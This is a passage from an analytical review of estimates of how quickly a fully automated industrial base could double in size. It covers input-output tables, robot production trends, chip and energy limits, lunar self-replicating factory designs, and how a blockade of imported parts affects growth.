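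The comparison supports a doubling time of one to two years, and it makes it unlikely that the fast growth comes from a peculiarity of the American data. The estimates are not accurate enough to rank countries, however. Germany comes out slower than Greece, even though it is one of the world's leading makers of machine tools. German firms may use more capital-heavy methods, or statisticians may value old equipment differently in the two countries. A base growing at the French rate would overtake one ten times its size growing at the German rate in about eight years, but these figures are not good grounds for expecting that result, because their errors are as large as differences that could decide a race between two automated economies.

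### Two quicker estimates, and why payback time is not doubling time

Davidson and Hadshar's essay for Forethought reaches a similar answer without tables. They start with the time a factory takes to produce its own value in new equipment. American manufacturing used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to add $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, so the sector would take about two years. (The essay mistakenly gives these figures in billions, but the ratio is the same.) This leaves out the cost of labour, which is very roughly half the cost of producing equipment, but they expect round-the-clock operation to more than make up for that. They treat the time needed to build factories as a small factor, because builders in a hurry have finished very ambitious ones in under a year. Better management by AI could then shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and they estimate that it would end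 up at about a year or less.

Davidson and Hadshar's other estimate is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the average productivity would earn $240,000, so at a price of $100,000 it would recover its cost in five months. But that price assumes that the manufacturer uses existing factories and recovers their cost over about ten years. To double in a year, robots would have to build new factories and recover the cost in that year, which makes the factory's share of the price about ten times larger. Building factories in weeks would also cost far more than building them at the usual pace. These two corrections lengthen the estimate to one or two years, and free AI labour shortens it to about one year. They give this method less weight.

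The essay inverts both of its formulas for doubling time, dividing the factory's yearly value added by its capital and the robot's wage by its cost. Taken literally, the robot formula gives 2.4 years instead of five months. The worked examples use the correct ratios, so the mistake doesn't affect the results. The essay's differing estimates are a larger source of uncertainty, since the summary gives about one year while the appendix ends by suggesting "a few years".

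Both methods find a payback time, the time a machine needs to produce its own value. This is longer than the doubling time if the economy reinvests its output as it goes along. Suppose capital K pays for itself in P years, so that it produces K/P of new capital a year:

dK/dt = K / P

The solution is K(t) = K₀ × e^(t/P), which reaches 2K₀ when t = 0.693 × P, so a payback time of one year gives a doubling time of 8.3 months. The doubling time would equal the payback time only if the economy saved a full year's output and installed it all at once. Davidson and Hadshar's two years for manufacturing become 1.4 years under continuous reinvestment, before their other adjustments.

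Construction delays, however, lengthen the doubling time. By the formula for delays, an average delay of about half the payback time makes the doubling time equal to the payback time. Treating the two as equal, as Davidson and Hadshar do, is therefore a smaller error than it seems.

Shulman warns against judging the whole industrial base by the payback time of one robot, and Binder's figures are consistent with this. A $30,000 robot doing work worth $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, and a server would do so in about one week. Binder's automated economy still takes about a year to double, because robots make up only 1.4% of its output and data centres 0.5%.

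The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and his colleague Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the factory method, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his work. They all infer physical growth from the value of capital and its annual output.

### Fixed production methods

Binder's Part 1 assumes that robots work in 2017 factories using 2017 methods. Firms chose those methods when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap, and full automation would reverse both. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimates how much faster the economy could grow if it adapted to this change using only technology that exists now or existed in the past.

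The safest saving comes from removing things that serve only people, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. Combined with faster construction, this gives a growth rate of 0.88 per year, or a doubling time of a little over nine months. AI could also run the average plant more like the best ones. The top tenth of plants in a typical industry get about 50% more output from the same inputs, and Binder assumes AI could eliminate about a third of the spread between plants.

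Equipment could also be cheaper and wear out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it grows a billion-fold during the life of a 30-year machine, so building a machine to last that long is wasteful. Since robots and computing would replace a worker for about 8% of the present wage, firms could use more labour and less equipment. All four changes together give a continuous growth rate of 1.28 to 1.41 a year, so the economy would double in about six months.

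Old tables offer another way to test the effect of cheap labour. The free-labour growth rate of the American economy has fallen by more than half over the past seven decades, as firms replaced workers with machinery. This raised output per worker but also the capital needed per unit of output. A 1947 steel mill used more workers and less equipment, so it would suit an economy that could manufacture its workers. Binder therefore has a computer choose the cheapest method from five different years for each good he can compare across time. With only goods measured in physical units, and with what serves people removed, the rate is 1.12. With every comparable good and the changes to management and durability, it rises to between 1.69 and 1.84.

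Binder's central range for the growth rate is 1 to 2 a year, or doubling in four to eight months. The best-supported results, 0.88 and 1.12, are near the bottom of that range and correspond to doubling in seven to nine months. Doubling in four months would require several uncertain changes to work together and construction to match the fastest speeds yet achieved, with no time lost to regulation. Binder also has not recalculated how the new mix of methods would affect ore and fuel. Still, his Part 1 estimate is probably too slow because it holds methods fixed at those of 2017. Later improvements in technology might also change the doubling time.

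### Dollars and physical quantities

The tables measure inputs in dollars, but building machines takes physical quantities of materials such as steel and copper. Binder replies that the entries are detailed enough to closely track the underlying tonnes and kilowatt-hours. The mathematics supports him more strongly than he claims. If every sector made one product and sold it to all buyers at the same price, prices would not affect the growth rate. Doubling the price of steel would double every entry for steel as an input and halve every entry for the inputs to a dollar's worth of steel. The eigenvalue would stay the same because the price change would only alter the unit in which steel is measured.

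Real sectors make many products, which the price argument does not address. A sector for industrial machinery might include both simple pumps and a specialised tool that only one firm can make. The model assumes that the whole sector can expand in proportion, so it would miss a bottleneck in the specialised tool. The American rate fell when Binder moved from 398 sectors to 45, which suggests that ordinary averaging lowers the estimate slightly. That comparison gives little evidence about products for which extra money could not quickly buy extra capacity.

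The estimates could be too fast because government tables record equipment at its depreciated value. A ten-year-old press may have lost half its value and still stamp as many parts as a new one, but a growing economy has to build new presses at full cost. If the average machine were recorded at 60% of its replacement cost but worked at full capacity, new capacity would need two-thirds more capital than the tables imply. Part of this error would cancel out, since young machines would also need little replacement. The error would also be smaller if machines lose output as they age.

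### Whether machines will do all the work

The economists who forecast only a few percentage points of extra growth reject the premise that machines will do all the work. They do not dispute how quickly robot-run factories could build more factories. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* cites a 2024 paper by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, as an example. Binder says a laureate's widely cited forecast of about 1% extra American output over a decade essentially assumes that AI will stay at its 2023 abilities.

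The assumption that AI's abilities will stay fixed has held up poorly for software. Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. But running a foundry is a different kind of work, and he says that current systems are not close to AGI. He argues that AI will master this work because robots have long been strong and precise enough, and have lacked only the intelligence to direct them. Remote-controlled machines have handled radioactive material since the 1940s, which is decent evidence about the hardware but does not show that an AI could replace the skilled human operators across an entire economy.

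Some objections to explosive growth do not apply to Binder's calculation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* cites evidence that each unit of research effort yields less than it used to. This appears to undermine forecasts that rely on research speeding up further research, but Binder's calculation assumes no research.

The historical objection is stronger. The sceptic in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in Asterisk, observes that electricity, industrial chemistry and computers each transformed material life without explosive growth. None of them removed the need for workers, so the record is compatible with Binder's result. But that record is also a reason to doubt that the next technology will remove the need completely.

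Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum. He commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. He is right, because an input-output table contains no information about whether robots will learn to do a pipefitter's job or whether governments will let them. Binder estimates how fast industry could double if those conditions were met. Someone who gives full automation a 10% chance should still use a doubling time of about a year for that scenario, rather than stretching it to ten years to reflect the doubt.

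## How would the doubling time change as the build-up goes on?

An automated industrial base that grew out of an ordinary economy would probably need four or five years to double for the first time. The second doubling might take about two years, and later ones less than a year if the base redesigned its factories as it grew. Energy supply alone would not rule out doubling every few weeks, but that is a limit, not a forecast. The catch-up times worked out earlier assume fixed doubling times, so they are too short for a challenger that first has to convert its industry and could be too long for a race that lasts into the faster stages.

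### Why electricity is slow to start

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the American economy from the day machines can do all its work. He keeps today's production methods and imagines a planner who decides, at every moment, which plants to run and which to enlarge. No industry can produce more than its equipment allows. New equipment can come only from the output left after supplying factories with materials, replacing worn-out machines and giving consumers as much as they get now.

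The planner's final goal makes little difference to most of the build-up, a result economists call the turnpike theorem. Someone who wants as many shoes as possible in 20 years should first build up the fastest-growing mix of industries and switch to making shoes only near the end, much as a driver on a long trip goes out of the way to reach a motorway.

Output of machinery and primary metals doubles within months in this model. The United States makes so little of them, compared with what rapid growth requires, that shifting a modest amount of resources to them multiplies production. Electricity and other utilities grow much more slowly, because they are already a large part of the economy and each new power plant takes a lot of equipment. Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size, since everything else uses energy.

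| Utilities output, compared with today | Plants keep present hours | Plants run round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

With plants running round the clock, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. By then the economy has nearly reached its fastest-growing mix, and it settles into doubling about once a year.

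Scrapping existing buildings and equipment for parts would save a few months at most. The country has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but most of what a growing economy could spare is housing, shops and offices, which are of little use for building factories. Much of the rest makes things people need.

Binder also describes a simpler arrangement that is closer to a small challenger's position. Investors set up a separate group of fully automated factories and give it a share *f* of the existing economy's yearly output Y. The group reinvests everything it makes, so its capital K grows according to

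dK/dt = gK + fY

and, starting from nothing, reaches

K(t) = (fY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

The share *f* raises or lowers the whole curve but doesn't affect the eventual growth rate. If investors put in 13% of American output, about what now goes into buildings, equipment and housing, total output would double in about five years. With 0.1%, it would take about 12 years. An incumbent that cut off more than 99% of a rival's outside investment would therefore delay the rival by about seven years, which is a long time in a race but not a permanent stop. The formula assumes that the outside economy can supply whatever the new factories cannot yet make.

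### Saving more and building faster

These times leave out construction delays. Binder thinks an automated economy could cut the average delay to between 0.3 and 0.5 years. A delay of that length would lengthen the first doubling of utilities from 2.4 years to about four. Consumption also slows growth. Without delays, utilities double in 2.6 years if the economy saves half its output and in 3.8 years if it saves 30%.

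If the economy saves half its output and new capital takes half a year to come into use, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. If it saves 30% and the delay is one year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. A government preparing for war could speed up the early build-up by holding down consumption. Saving more than about 70% brings no further gain, because the industries that make equipment cannot expand any faster.

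The slow start makes catching up take much longer. A challenger that begins at a tenth of the incumbent's size and doubles every year catches up in 3.5 years if the incumbent doubles every 20 years. If the challenger's whole base grew like utilities in the round-the-clock case without delays, it would need about 5.5 years. With half its output saved, half-year delays, and two years for each doubling after the second, it would need about ten. A challenger could avoid some of the slow start by buying the right machines abroad or building them up beforehand. Binder's model leaves out buying abroad because it holds net exports fixed. He grants that building up beforehand is likely, since an economy close to full automation would probably have shifted towards making equipment already.

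In their essay for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers, before robots take over. More productive workers account for a factor of two, better-run organisations for three, and people moving into manual work for another two. Better management might well get more from existing plants. But Binder's model economy needs almost five years to produce eight times as much electricity, even with robots working round the clock and no construction delays. A tenfold rise in output in a much shorter time would require factories to use far less energy and equipment per unit.

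### How quickly robot production is growing

Factories already make robots in quantity, so robot output gives some evidence about the early stages of the build-up. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates robot output in 2025.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
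| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

The six-month figure for humanoids is weak evidence of how fast an industrial base could double. Output was tiny at the start, and most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity because the machines can't yet do much useful work. If the trend continued, factories would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031, an extrapolation Denain and Rivière consider very speculative. Output of a new product can also grow this fast while the existing industries that supply its steel, motors and electricity barely grow. According to Forethought, the world's total number of robots most recently took six years to double.

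Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand became almost unlimited. Wars and other sudden shocks have typically multiplied an industry's yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. With the same speed-up, four-legged robots would double every 5 to 8 months, and arms, drones and wheeled robots every 10 to 16 months. Two of their cases fall outside the 1.4 to 2.2 range. American synthetic rubber in the Second World War sped up by a factor of more than four, and small attack drones after the invasion of Ukraine by only about 1.2.

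Factories and gears would limit humanoid production in the first years. A new plant takes six to nine months to build in China if money is no object, and usually two years or more in the West, although American firms have converted car plants in under a year. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. If robot makers bought the entire world supply, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the 2025 output. Reducer makers could expand without the clean rooms that chip factories require.

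If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Making ten million a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, with 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. That is a small workforce for a large country, so a shortage of workers need not hold back the first wave of robots.

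Binder's model reaches 20 million robots around the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. He compares this with Denain and Rivière's range for Epoch AI, 5 to 15 million a year, and concludes that his early figures are reasonable. The comparison supports only the first few years, because Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories and mostly set aside robots building robots, which would keep growth going in Binder's model. Their robot count also doesn't show how soon electricity would double, and electricity slows his modeled economy most.

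### Would chips hold everything else back?

Every automated worker needs computing power, and advanced chips come from some of the most complex factories in the world. A reader commenting on *AI Industrial Takeoff — Part 1*, the LessWrong version of Binder's first instalment, suggested that chip production could be the main obstacle to doubling industry. The reader thought doubling it every year with current technology might be difficult, but still expected a fairly fast industrial explosion.

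Binder replied that chips make up too small a share of the economy's equipment to hold back growth, even on pessimistic assumptions about cost. He argued that the economy can make up for long construction times by building more chip plants. But he had not investigated the problem in detail, and said a bottleneck inside a larger sector might not show up in his tables. If AI needed a thousand times as much computing as he assumed, the cost could slow growth considerably, but he expected that problem to fade as computing got cheaper.

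The reader was not persuaded, because the dispute is about whether extra money can buy a huge expansion of a very complex industry. The shortage might appear at the fourth doubling instead of the first.

Suppose chip plants take three years to build and industry grows at a continuous rate of 0.6 a year. The economy will be six times as large when a plant opens as when work on it begins, so investors must spend six times as much on chip plants as they would if plants opened immediately. That would raise spending on chip plants from, say, 0.5% of output to 3%, which a fast-growing economy could afford. Binder is therefore probably right about steady growth. But extra spending would not make a three-year plant open any sooner, and it helps less if one firm makes a machine that every plant needs. A race that lasts only a few years could be over before the new plants opened.

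Two other works that seem to support the sceptics address different questions. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* considers an AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed, whereas Binder's machines also do the physical work of building and running the plants. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (2025), conclude that shortages of skilled people make it unlikely that all the chips produced by 2034 will provide more than 10³⁶ calculations in total. Full automation would remove those shortages.

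Their ceiling is also far above what Binder's economy would need. At his figure of 10¹⁵ calculations a second for a human brain, 10³⁶ calculations would run about 30 trillion brains for a year, or several thousand for every person alive. The ceiling itself would not stop the first few doublings, but this does not settle the dispute, because actual output could fall far short of the ceiling.

### Faster factories and learning curves

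A growing base would switch from 2017-style factories to new designs. Binder estimates that a redesigned economy, with no new technology, would double every four to eight months. The doubling time would fall to that level gradually, because most of the savings come from building different factories, and the old ones stay in use for a while.

Choosing recipes from old input-output tables shows where labour-heavy production would help. Binder could compare 97 of his 398 sectors across time. For many heavy materials, the computer picks recipes from the oldest tables, because those industries have since added the most equipment per tonne. For most machinery, it picks recipes from 1987, partly because older machines differ too much from modern ones to compare.

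Some of Binder's figures for cheaper, shorter-lived equipment have a weak basis. He estimated how far each type could change by asking the AI model Claude to judge which components had room for a cheaper design. He says these estimates are not based on measurements, though he trusts the total more than the individual figures.

Factories also improve as they gain experience. On a learning curve, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Davidson and Hadshar use this pattern in their Forethought essay to estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubles after every *n* doublings of the base, then

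g = g₀ × (K/K₀)^(1/n)

where g₀ is the starting growth rate and K₀ the starting size. The time the base needs to grow X-fold is

t = (n/g₀) × (1 − X^(−1/n))

For a base that would double every year at its starting rate, the formula gives these times:

| Growth of the base | Growth rate never changes | Doubles after 5 doublings | Doubles after 3 | Doubles after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 3.0 years | 2.5 years | 2.2 years | 1.3 years |
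| 64-fold | 6.0 years | 4.1 years | 3.2 years | 1.4 years |
| 1,024-fold | 10.0 years | 5.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.4 years |

The formula breaks down in the last column, where it predicts infinite size after 1.44 years. Physical limits and construction delays would slow growth long before that.

If growth depends only on the cost of equipment, costs must halve every time the base doubles for the growth rate to double as well. If the growth rate doubles only once every five doublings of the base, costs need to fall by just 13% per doubling. The slower rate seems more believable for a whole industrial base. Robots are new and few have been made, so their costs could fall quickly, but they make up a tiny part of Binder's automated economy. Steel and aluminium matter much more, and industry has already made enormous quantities of both. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* reports that the best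 iron and aluminium plants use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy, and that this ratio has barely changed in decades. Cheaper equipment and faster construction could still help, but the energy cost has little room to fall.

Acceleration makes a head start more valuable. In the earlier case, a challenger that gained a lead and was then copied kept the same relative lead for ever. Suppose instead that two bases start at the same size, one a year before the other, and both follow the middle learning curve, where the growth rate doubles with every three doublings in size. The earlier base is 2.2 times as large when the second begins, 2.9 times a year later and 5.4 times a year after that. These figures assume that each side learns only from its own production. If the later side could copy the better machines, it would fall behind much less.

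Construction time limits the acceleration. If new factories take an average of six months to come into use, a base that doubles every month grows to 64 times its size in that time. By the formula for delays, the capital already in use would have to produce its own value in about 16 hours. With a delay of one month, it would have about 22 days. Doubling times of weeks therefore require much faster construction as well as better machines. Robots working day and night could shorten many jobs, but concrete would still need time to set and furnace linings to cure.

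### How soon a power system can repay its energy

A power system takes energy to build and cannot power its own expansion until it is running. Its energy payback time, P, is how long it takes to produce as much energy as went into building it. Even if nothing else limited it, the growth rate could not exceed 1/P, so the doubling time would be at least 0.693 × P.

*The AI industrial explosion part 4* puts the payback time for electricity generation with present solar panels at 1.6 years, so a solar economy could double every 13 months at best. Including everything else such an economy must build raises the doubling time to about 17 months. An economy that burned fossil fuels could double in about seven months. Even if energy were free, doubling would take five and a half months, because steel, machine tools and other equipment would then limit growth.

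Binder then designs a solar system for the fastest possible growth. Today's panels last 25 years, and most of their mass protects them from decades of weather. His panels would last one year and would be thin plastic sheets, similar to the film that farmers lay over soil, with layers of light-absorbing perovskite inside. The sheets would weigh about 100 grams per square metre, and robots would unroll them and staple them to the ground. Batteries made mainly from iron ore would store power for the night, and aluminium cables would carry power up to 1,000 kilometres.

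The materials and assembly for this system would repay their energy in 10.4 days. But the smelters and other factories that make the parts take energy to build too, and a fast-growing base has little time to spread that cost over their output. If the base grows at a rate *g*, its average factory is only 1/*g* old. Faster growth therefore raises the energy cost of each new panel, and the payback time becomes

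P = P₀ + Cg

Here P₀ is the payback time if factories were free and C measures how much energy the factories themselves contain. Since the fastest possible growth rate is 1/P,

Cg² + P₀g = 1

Binder's estimates are 10.4 days for P₀ and 154 days squared for C. The solution is a growth rate of about 0.054 a day, which means doubling every 13 days. Processing materials and building the factories also take time, so some of the energy is used well before any power is generated.

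| Included for the 1,000-kilometre system | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy for materials and assembly | 7 days |
| The same, plus time to process materials | 9 days |
| Energy for materials, assembly and factories | 13 days |
| All of these, plus time to build factories | 16 days |

Across Binder's designs, the final doubling time ranges from 9 to 23 days. A system that had storage and used its power where it was generated could double in about ten days. That gives a compact territory a small advantage, provided it has enough land. These figures assume the factories stand side by side. A few days of transport and waiting at each link in the supply chain would take longer than the day or two of processing. Even with delays of up to 12 days at every link, the final doubling time stays between about ten days and a month.

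The design depends on technology that nobody has proved at this scale. One catalyst in the battery must last a year but has worked for only hundreds of hours in tests, though Binder says a simpler one would be only slightly less efficient. He also used Claude to size the factories. His aluminium smelter has an energy payback time of 16 days, compared with 38 for the equivalent part of today's economy. An error of that size would lengthen the doubling time, but not from weeks to years.

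A larger uncertainty is whether energy would still be the slowest part of the economy at this speed. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips might be slower, because they have longer supply chains and harder manufacturing steps than panels or metal. His figures show that energy supply alone would not prevent an industrial base from doubling in weeks, but they are not evidence that the whole base would double that fast.

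### What living things show about the limit

Davidson and Hadshar also use animals to argue that replication in days or weeks is possible. In good conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in a few days and rats in several weeks. Both have muscles, senses and a brain, which makes them a better comparison for robots than bacteria.

But a fruit fly lives on sugar that a plant has already made, and neither flies nor rats have to mine ore or build a power station, so their doubling times leave out most of the work an industrial base must do for itself. Plants and algae are closer to an industrial base in that they collect their own sunlight. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the Forethought essay cites duckweed, a small floating plant that doubles in days, and argues that no law of physics requires solar panels to take a year to repay their energy. Binder's design supports that conclusion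 more directly, because it uses materials that could power a factory.

*The AI industrial explosion part 4* notes that the fastest algae double every couple of hours. But algae do not generate electricity, hold up large structures or move energy over long distances, so an economy could not run on anything like them. An industrial base has much more to copy than a cell that makes only more cells, because it also has to produce steel, motors and weapons.

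Biology does not set a minimum doubling time for machines. Evolution favours organisms that survive drought, disease and predators, and many of them grow more slowly as a result. Engineers can also use metals and temperatures that no cell could tolerate. Industry might therefore double faster than the fastest known organism, or it might never match that speed.

Very small machines that built things molecule by molecule might combine some advantages of both. Binder calculates that they would still take weeks to double if they had to store energy overnight and send it long distances, since their batteries and cables would obey the same physics as ordinary ones. If they did everything where the sunlight fell, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days for energy production. Until a challenger invented such machines, its doubling time would depend on ordinary factories.

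## Could a small base copy itself without outside suppliers?

With present technology, a base of a few workshops almost certainly could not copy itself without outside suppliers, and even a medium-sized country would struggle without imported chips. Binder's doubling times come from tables of whole national economies, in which firms make nearly every bearing, valve and motor that other firms use. A small base can match those times only if it makes these parts itself or can keep buying them.

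### What closure means

A self-replicating system's closure is the share of its parts and materials that it makes itself. At 100% closure, a base could keep growing with only raw materials and sunlight or fuel from outside. Engineers often measure closure by weight, which can make a base look more independent than it is. Chips are light but expensive, so a base that made 96% of its machinery by weight might still import much more than 4% of it by value.

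*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath 1982), the record of a 1980 NASA summer study, distinguishes several kinds of closure. A base has materials closure if it can extract every substance it uses, and parts closure if it can turn those substances into every component of its machines. It has energy closure if it can generate enough power, in the right forms, to run these processes, and information closure if it can direct the work without outside help. A base that made all its own parts and power but depended on AI in another country's data centres would lack information closure, and an enemy could stop it by cutting the connection.

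A base also has to make enough of each part quickly enough. A workshop that makes ten good bearings a day would hold back a base that needs ten thousand. *Are self replicating machines feasible* adds that the base must make the tools as well as the parts, and each tool has parts of its own. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that the list of required parts stays finite only if each part on it requires fewer than one new part on average. At an average of 0.5, a starting list of 1,000 parts grows to 2,000. At 0.9 it grows to 10,000, and at 0.99 to 100,000.

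The list of parts and machines a self-copying base needs must be finite, because existing industry already reproduces itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of physical machines that copy themselves, cites the factories of the United States, which as a group have clearly produced more factories. It also cites Ford's River Rouge works near Detroit, begun in 1918, which made its own iron, steel, glass and engines. But River Rouge turned ore into cars, which is easier than turning ore into a second River Rouge. It also relied on ore shipped from northern Michigan and coal from West Virginia and Kentucky, so an enemy could have shut it down by cutting off those supplies.

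Freitas and Merkle offer computer viruses as proof of information closure. This is weak evidence because a virus copies itself onto computers that people have already built and does not need to run a foundry.

### Designs for a factory on the Moon

Most detailed designs are for the Moon, where the cost of launching supplies gives engineers a reason to do without them. A blockade would give engineers a similar reason to make a base on Earth self-sufficient.

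The NASA study proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon. Its robots would spend a year unpacking it, and it would then make 100 tons of its own components a year from lunar soil, using about 1.7 megawatts of solar power. After ten working years, there would be 512 factories if each built its own copy, or about 12,000 if all of them worked together on each new one. The doubling time would be 12 months in the first case and 8.3 months in the second, where output is put to use continuously instead of being accumulated for a year.

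However, the team assumed the one-year replication time as a reasonable working figure and then estimated what machines it would require, so the study is not independent evidence that industry could double in a year. The team chose the seed's mass partly because four Apollo missions could have landed roughly that much, and partly because some of the equipment was already close to its smallest workable size. The smallest practical acid plant for processing soil would weigh about a ton, and the design had two of 1.25 tons each.

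According to Freitas and Merkle, the team aimed for complete closure of materials, parts and energy, though not necessarily of information. The seed included a seven-ton chip plant. Proving parts closure would have required listing every part, down to the screws and springs, and a machine to make each one, but the team argued only that closure was plausible.

The team's calculations for materials show how much processing the last few percent can require. The table lists how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of machinery.

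| What the factory uses | Soil needed for complete materials closure |
|---|---|
| The 84 elements that American industry uses | 2,984 kg |
| 28 elements in common use | 1,631 kg |
| 18 elements, in a simplified design | 45 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would supply more than 90% of the material. Earth has richer ores than the Moon, so a base on Earth would need to dig much less, but a small territory may lack ore for some elements. Designing machines that use fewer elements would help in both places.

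Earlier studies concluded that space factories could achieve 90 to 96% closure. Engineers call the remaining parts "vitamin parts", after the nutrients that people need but can't make. Typical examples are chips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016; first published in a journal in 2013) proposes starting with less and building up to closure. The first machines, weighing about 7.7 tons in total, would make cruder ones 2.5 times as heavy. The industry would become more sophisticated over six generations, making 90% of its electronics in the third, then 95%, 99% and finally all of them. With 12 tons landed over about 20 years, the model ends with 156 tons of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. With 41 tons and faster manufacturing, it ends with as much as 40,000 tons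 and 100,000 robots.

A twelve-ton base would depend on Earth, where people would operate the early machines by remote control and supply chips until the fifth generation. In the slower case, the industry stays near 100 tons until it reaches full closure. Metzger and colleagues take this as support for NASA's figure, but the plateau depends on how much they chose to slow manufacturing.

The result also depends heavily on the speed of 3D printers. The main results assume 0.5 kilograms an hour. Commercial machines at the time printed 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour, and at that speed each generation might need ten years to build the next. Metzger and colleagues call their assessment very rough, and they leave out the cost of developing the technology.

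### What people have built

Physical demonstrations are much simpler than these designs. Freitas and Merkle describe a LEGO robot that assembled a copy of itself, but from ready-made parts. The NASA team had warned that using such parts can make the problem trivial, since a robot could then copy itself just by inserting a fuse into an otherwise finished twin. The LEGO robot reached the easiest of the team's milestones, which was for a machine to copy itself from finished parts. The harder ones were to do so from simple stock such as bars and plates, and then from raw materials.

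RepRap, a volunteer project, designs 3D printers that make many of their own plastic parts, but their owners have to buy the motors and electronics. Part size is another difficulty, because an ordinary milling machine can't make a part larger than its enclosed work space, according to the project's page on scaling. A factory can join small parts into larger ones, but this requires more assembly.

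*Mechanical Self-replication* (2024) models a machine that works like a living cell, with rules for sorting and joining parts. The paper uses computer simulations and does not try to build a working machine. One of the biggest problems in the model is jamming, in which one machine gets stuck and blocks others.

Moon missions have brought all their power, water and data storage with them, according to Space Settlement Progress' *A vision for industry on the Moon*. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity (2016)* argues that self-supporting lunar industry is feasible but would take several decades to establish. These works leave open whether machines could reach closure much sooner if AGI designed and directed them, and they contain no working example of a machine that copies itself from raw materials.

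### What happens when imports stop

Suppose a base starts at size 1, doubles every year, and imports parts that make up 5% of the value of its new machinery. For simplicity, its machines never wear out.

With open trade, the base pays for the parts with exports and doubles on schedule, but its imports have to double every year too. Metzger and colleagues found the same pattern in their model, where the mass of shipments would grow exponentially if Earth kept supplying the chips.

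If the base has only a stockpile, it grows normally until the parts run out. The number of doublings it can complete is

log₂(1 + s/m)

where *s* is the value of the stockpile as a share of the base's starting capital and *m* is the imported share of new capital, here 0.05. A stockpile worth 5% of the starting capital is enough for one doubling, and one worth 35% is enough for three. Ten doublings would take a stockpile worth 51 times the original base.

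A blockade might instead let through a fixed flow of parts, say the amount the base used in its first year. The base could then add only one unit of capital a year, so its growth would be linear after the first year. The second doubling would take two years and the third would take four.

| Year | Open trade | Stockpile worth 35% of starting capital | Fixed flow of imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
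| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 8 | 11 |

The incumbent starts at size 10 and doubles every 20 years. The base with open trade catches up in three and a half years. The base with the stockpile reaches 72% of the incumbent's size in the third year and then falls further behind. The base with a fixed flow of imports takes about 17 years to catch up.

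Wear makes a blockade more damaging. If a tenth of the imported parts fail each year, the base with the stockpile completes slightly fewer than three doublings and then shrinks by half in about seven years. The base with a fixed flow of imports can never exceed ten times its starting size, because at that size it needs all its imports for repairs. It never catches up with the incumbent.

These results assume that the base can't make any substitute for the missing parts. If it can make substitutes at ten times the import price, the foreign 5% of its costs becomes 50% of the original total, total costs rise by 45%, and the doubling time lengthens from 12 months to about 17. At a hundred times the import price, the doubling time is nearly six years. A challenger could therefore survive the loss of its imports if it had even a poor substitute for every imported part, but one essential part with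 no substitute would stop its growth.

### Why chips are the hardest case

Many factories have a minimum efficient scale, the smallest output at which they can produce at close to the lowest possible cost. That scale can be small for a furniture workshop, but a plant that makes advanced chips needs a complete set of very expensive machines whether it makes a thousand chips or a hundred million. Freitas and Merkle quote an engineer as saying that many tons of equipment go into making a few ounces of chips. Chips are therefore usually the first item on lists of "vitamin parts", the parts a base would import rather than make itself.

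NASA's seven-ton plant would have made early-1980s chips. A single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest patterns on today's chips, and one of those machines weighs more than the entire lunar seed. Davidson says in an essay for Forethought that no country could make semiconductors alone without a very large short-term loss of productivity, and that the United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows. He supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. A country that then doubled its output every year would recover in about 19 months. He thinks a large country might accept such a loss, or avoid it by reducing trade gradually. A small base might instead lose some products altogether.

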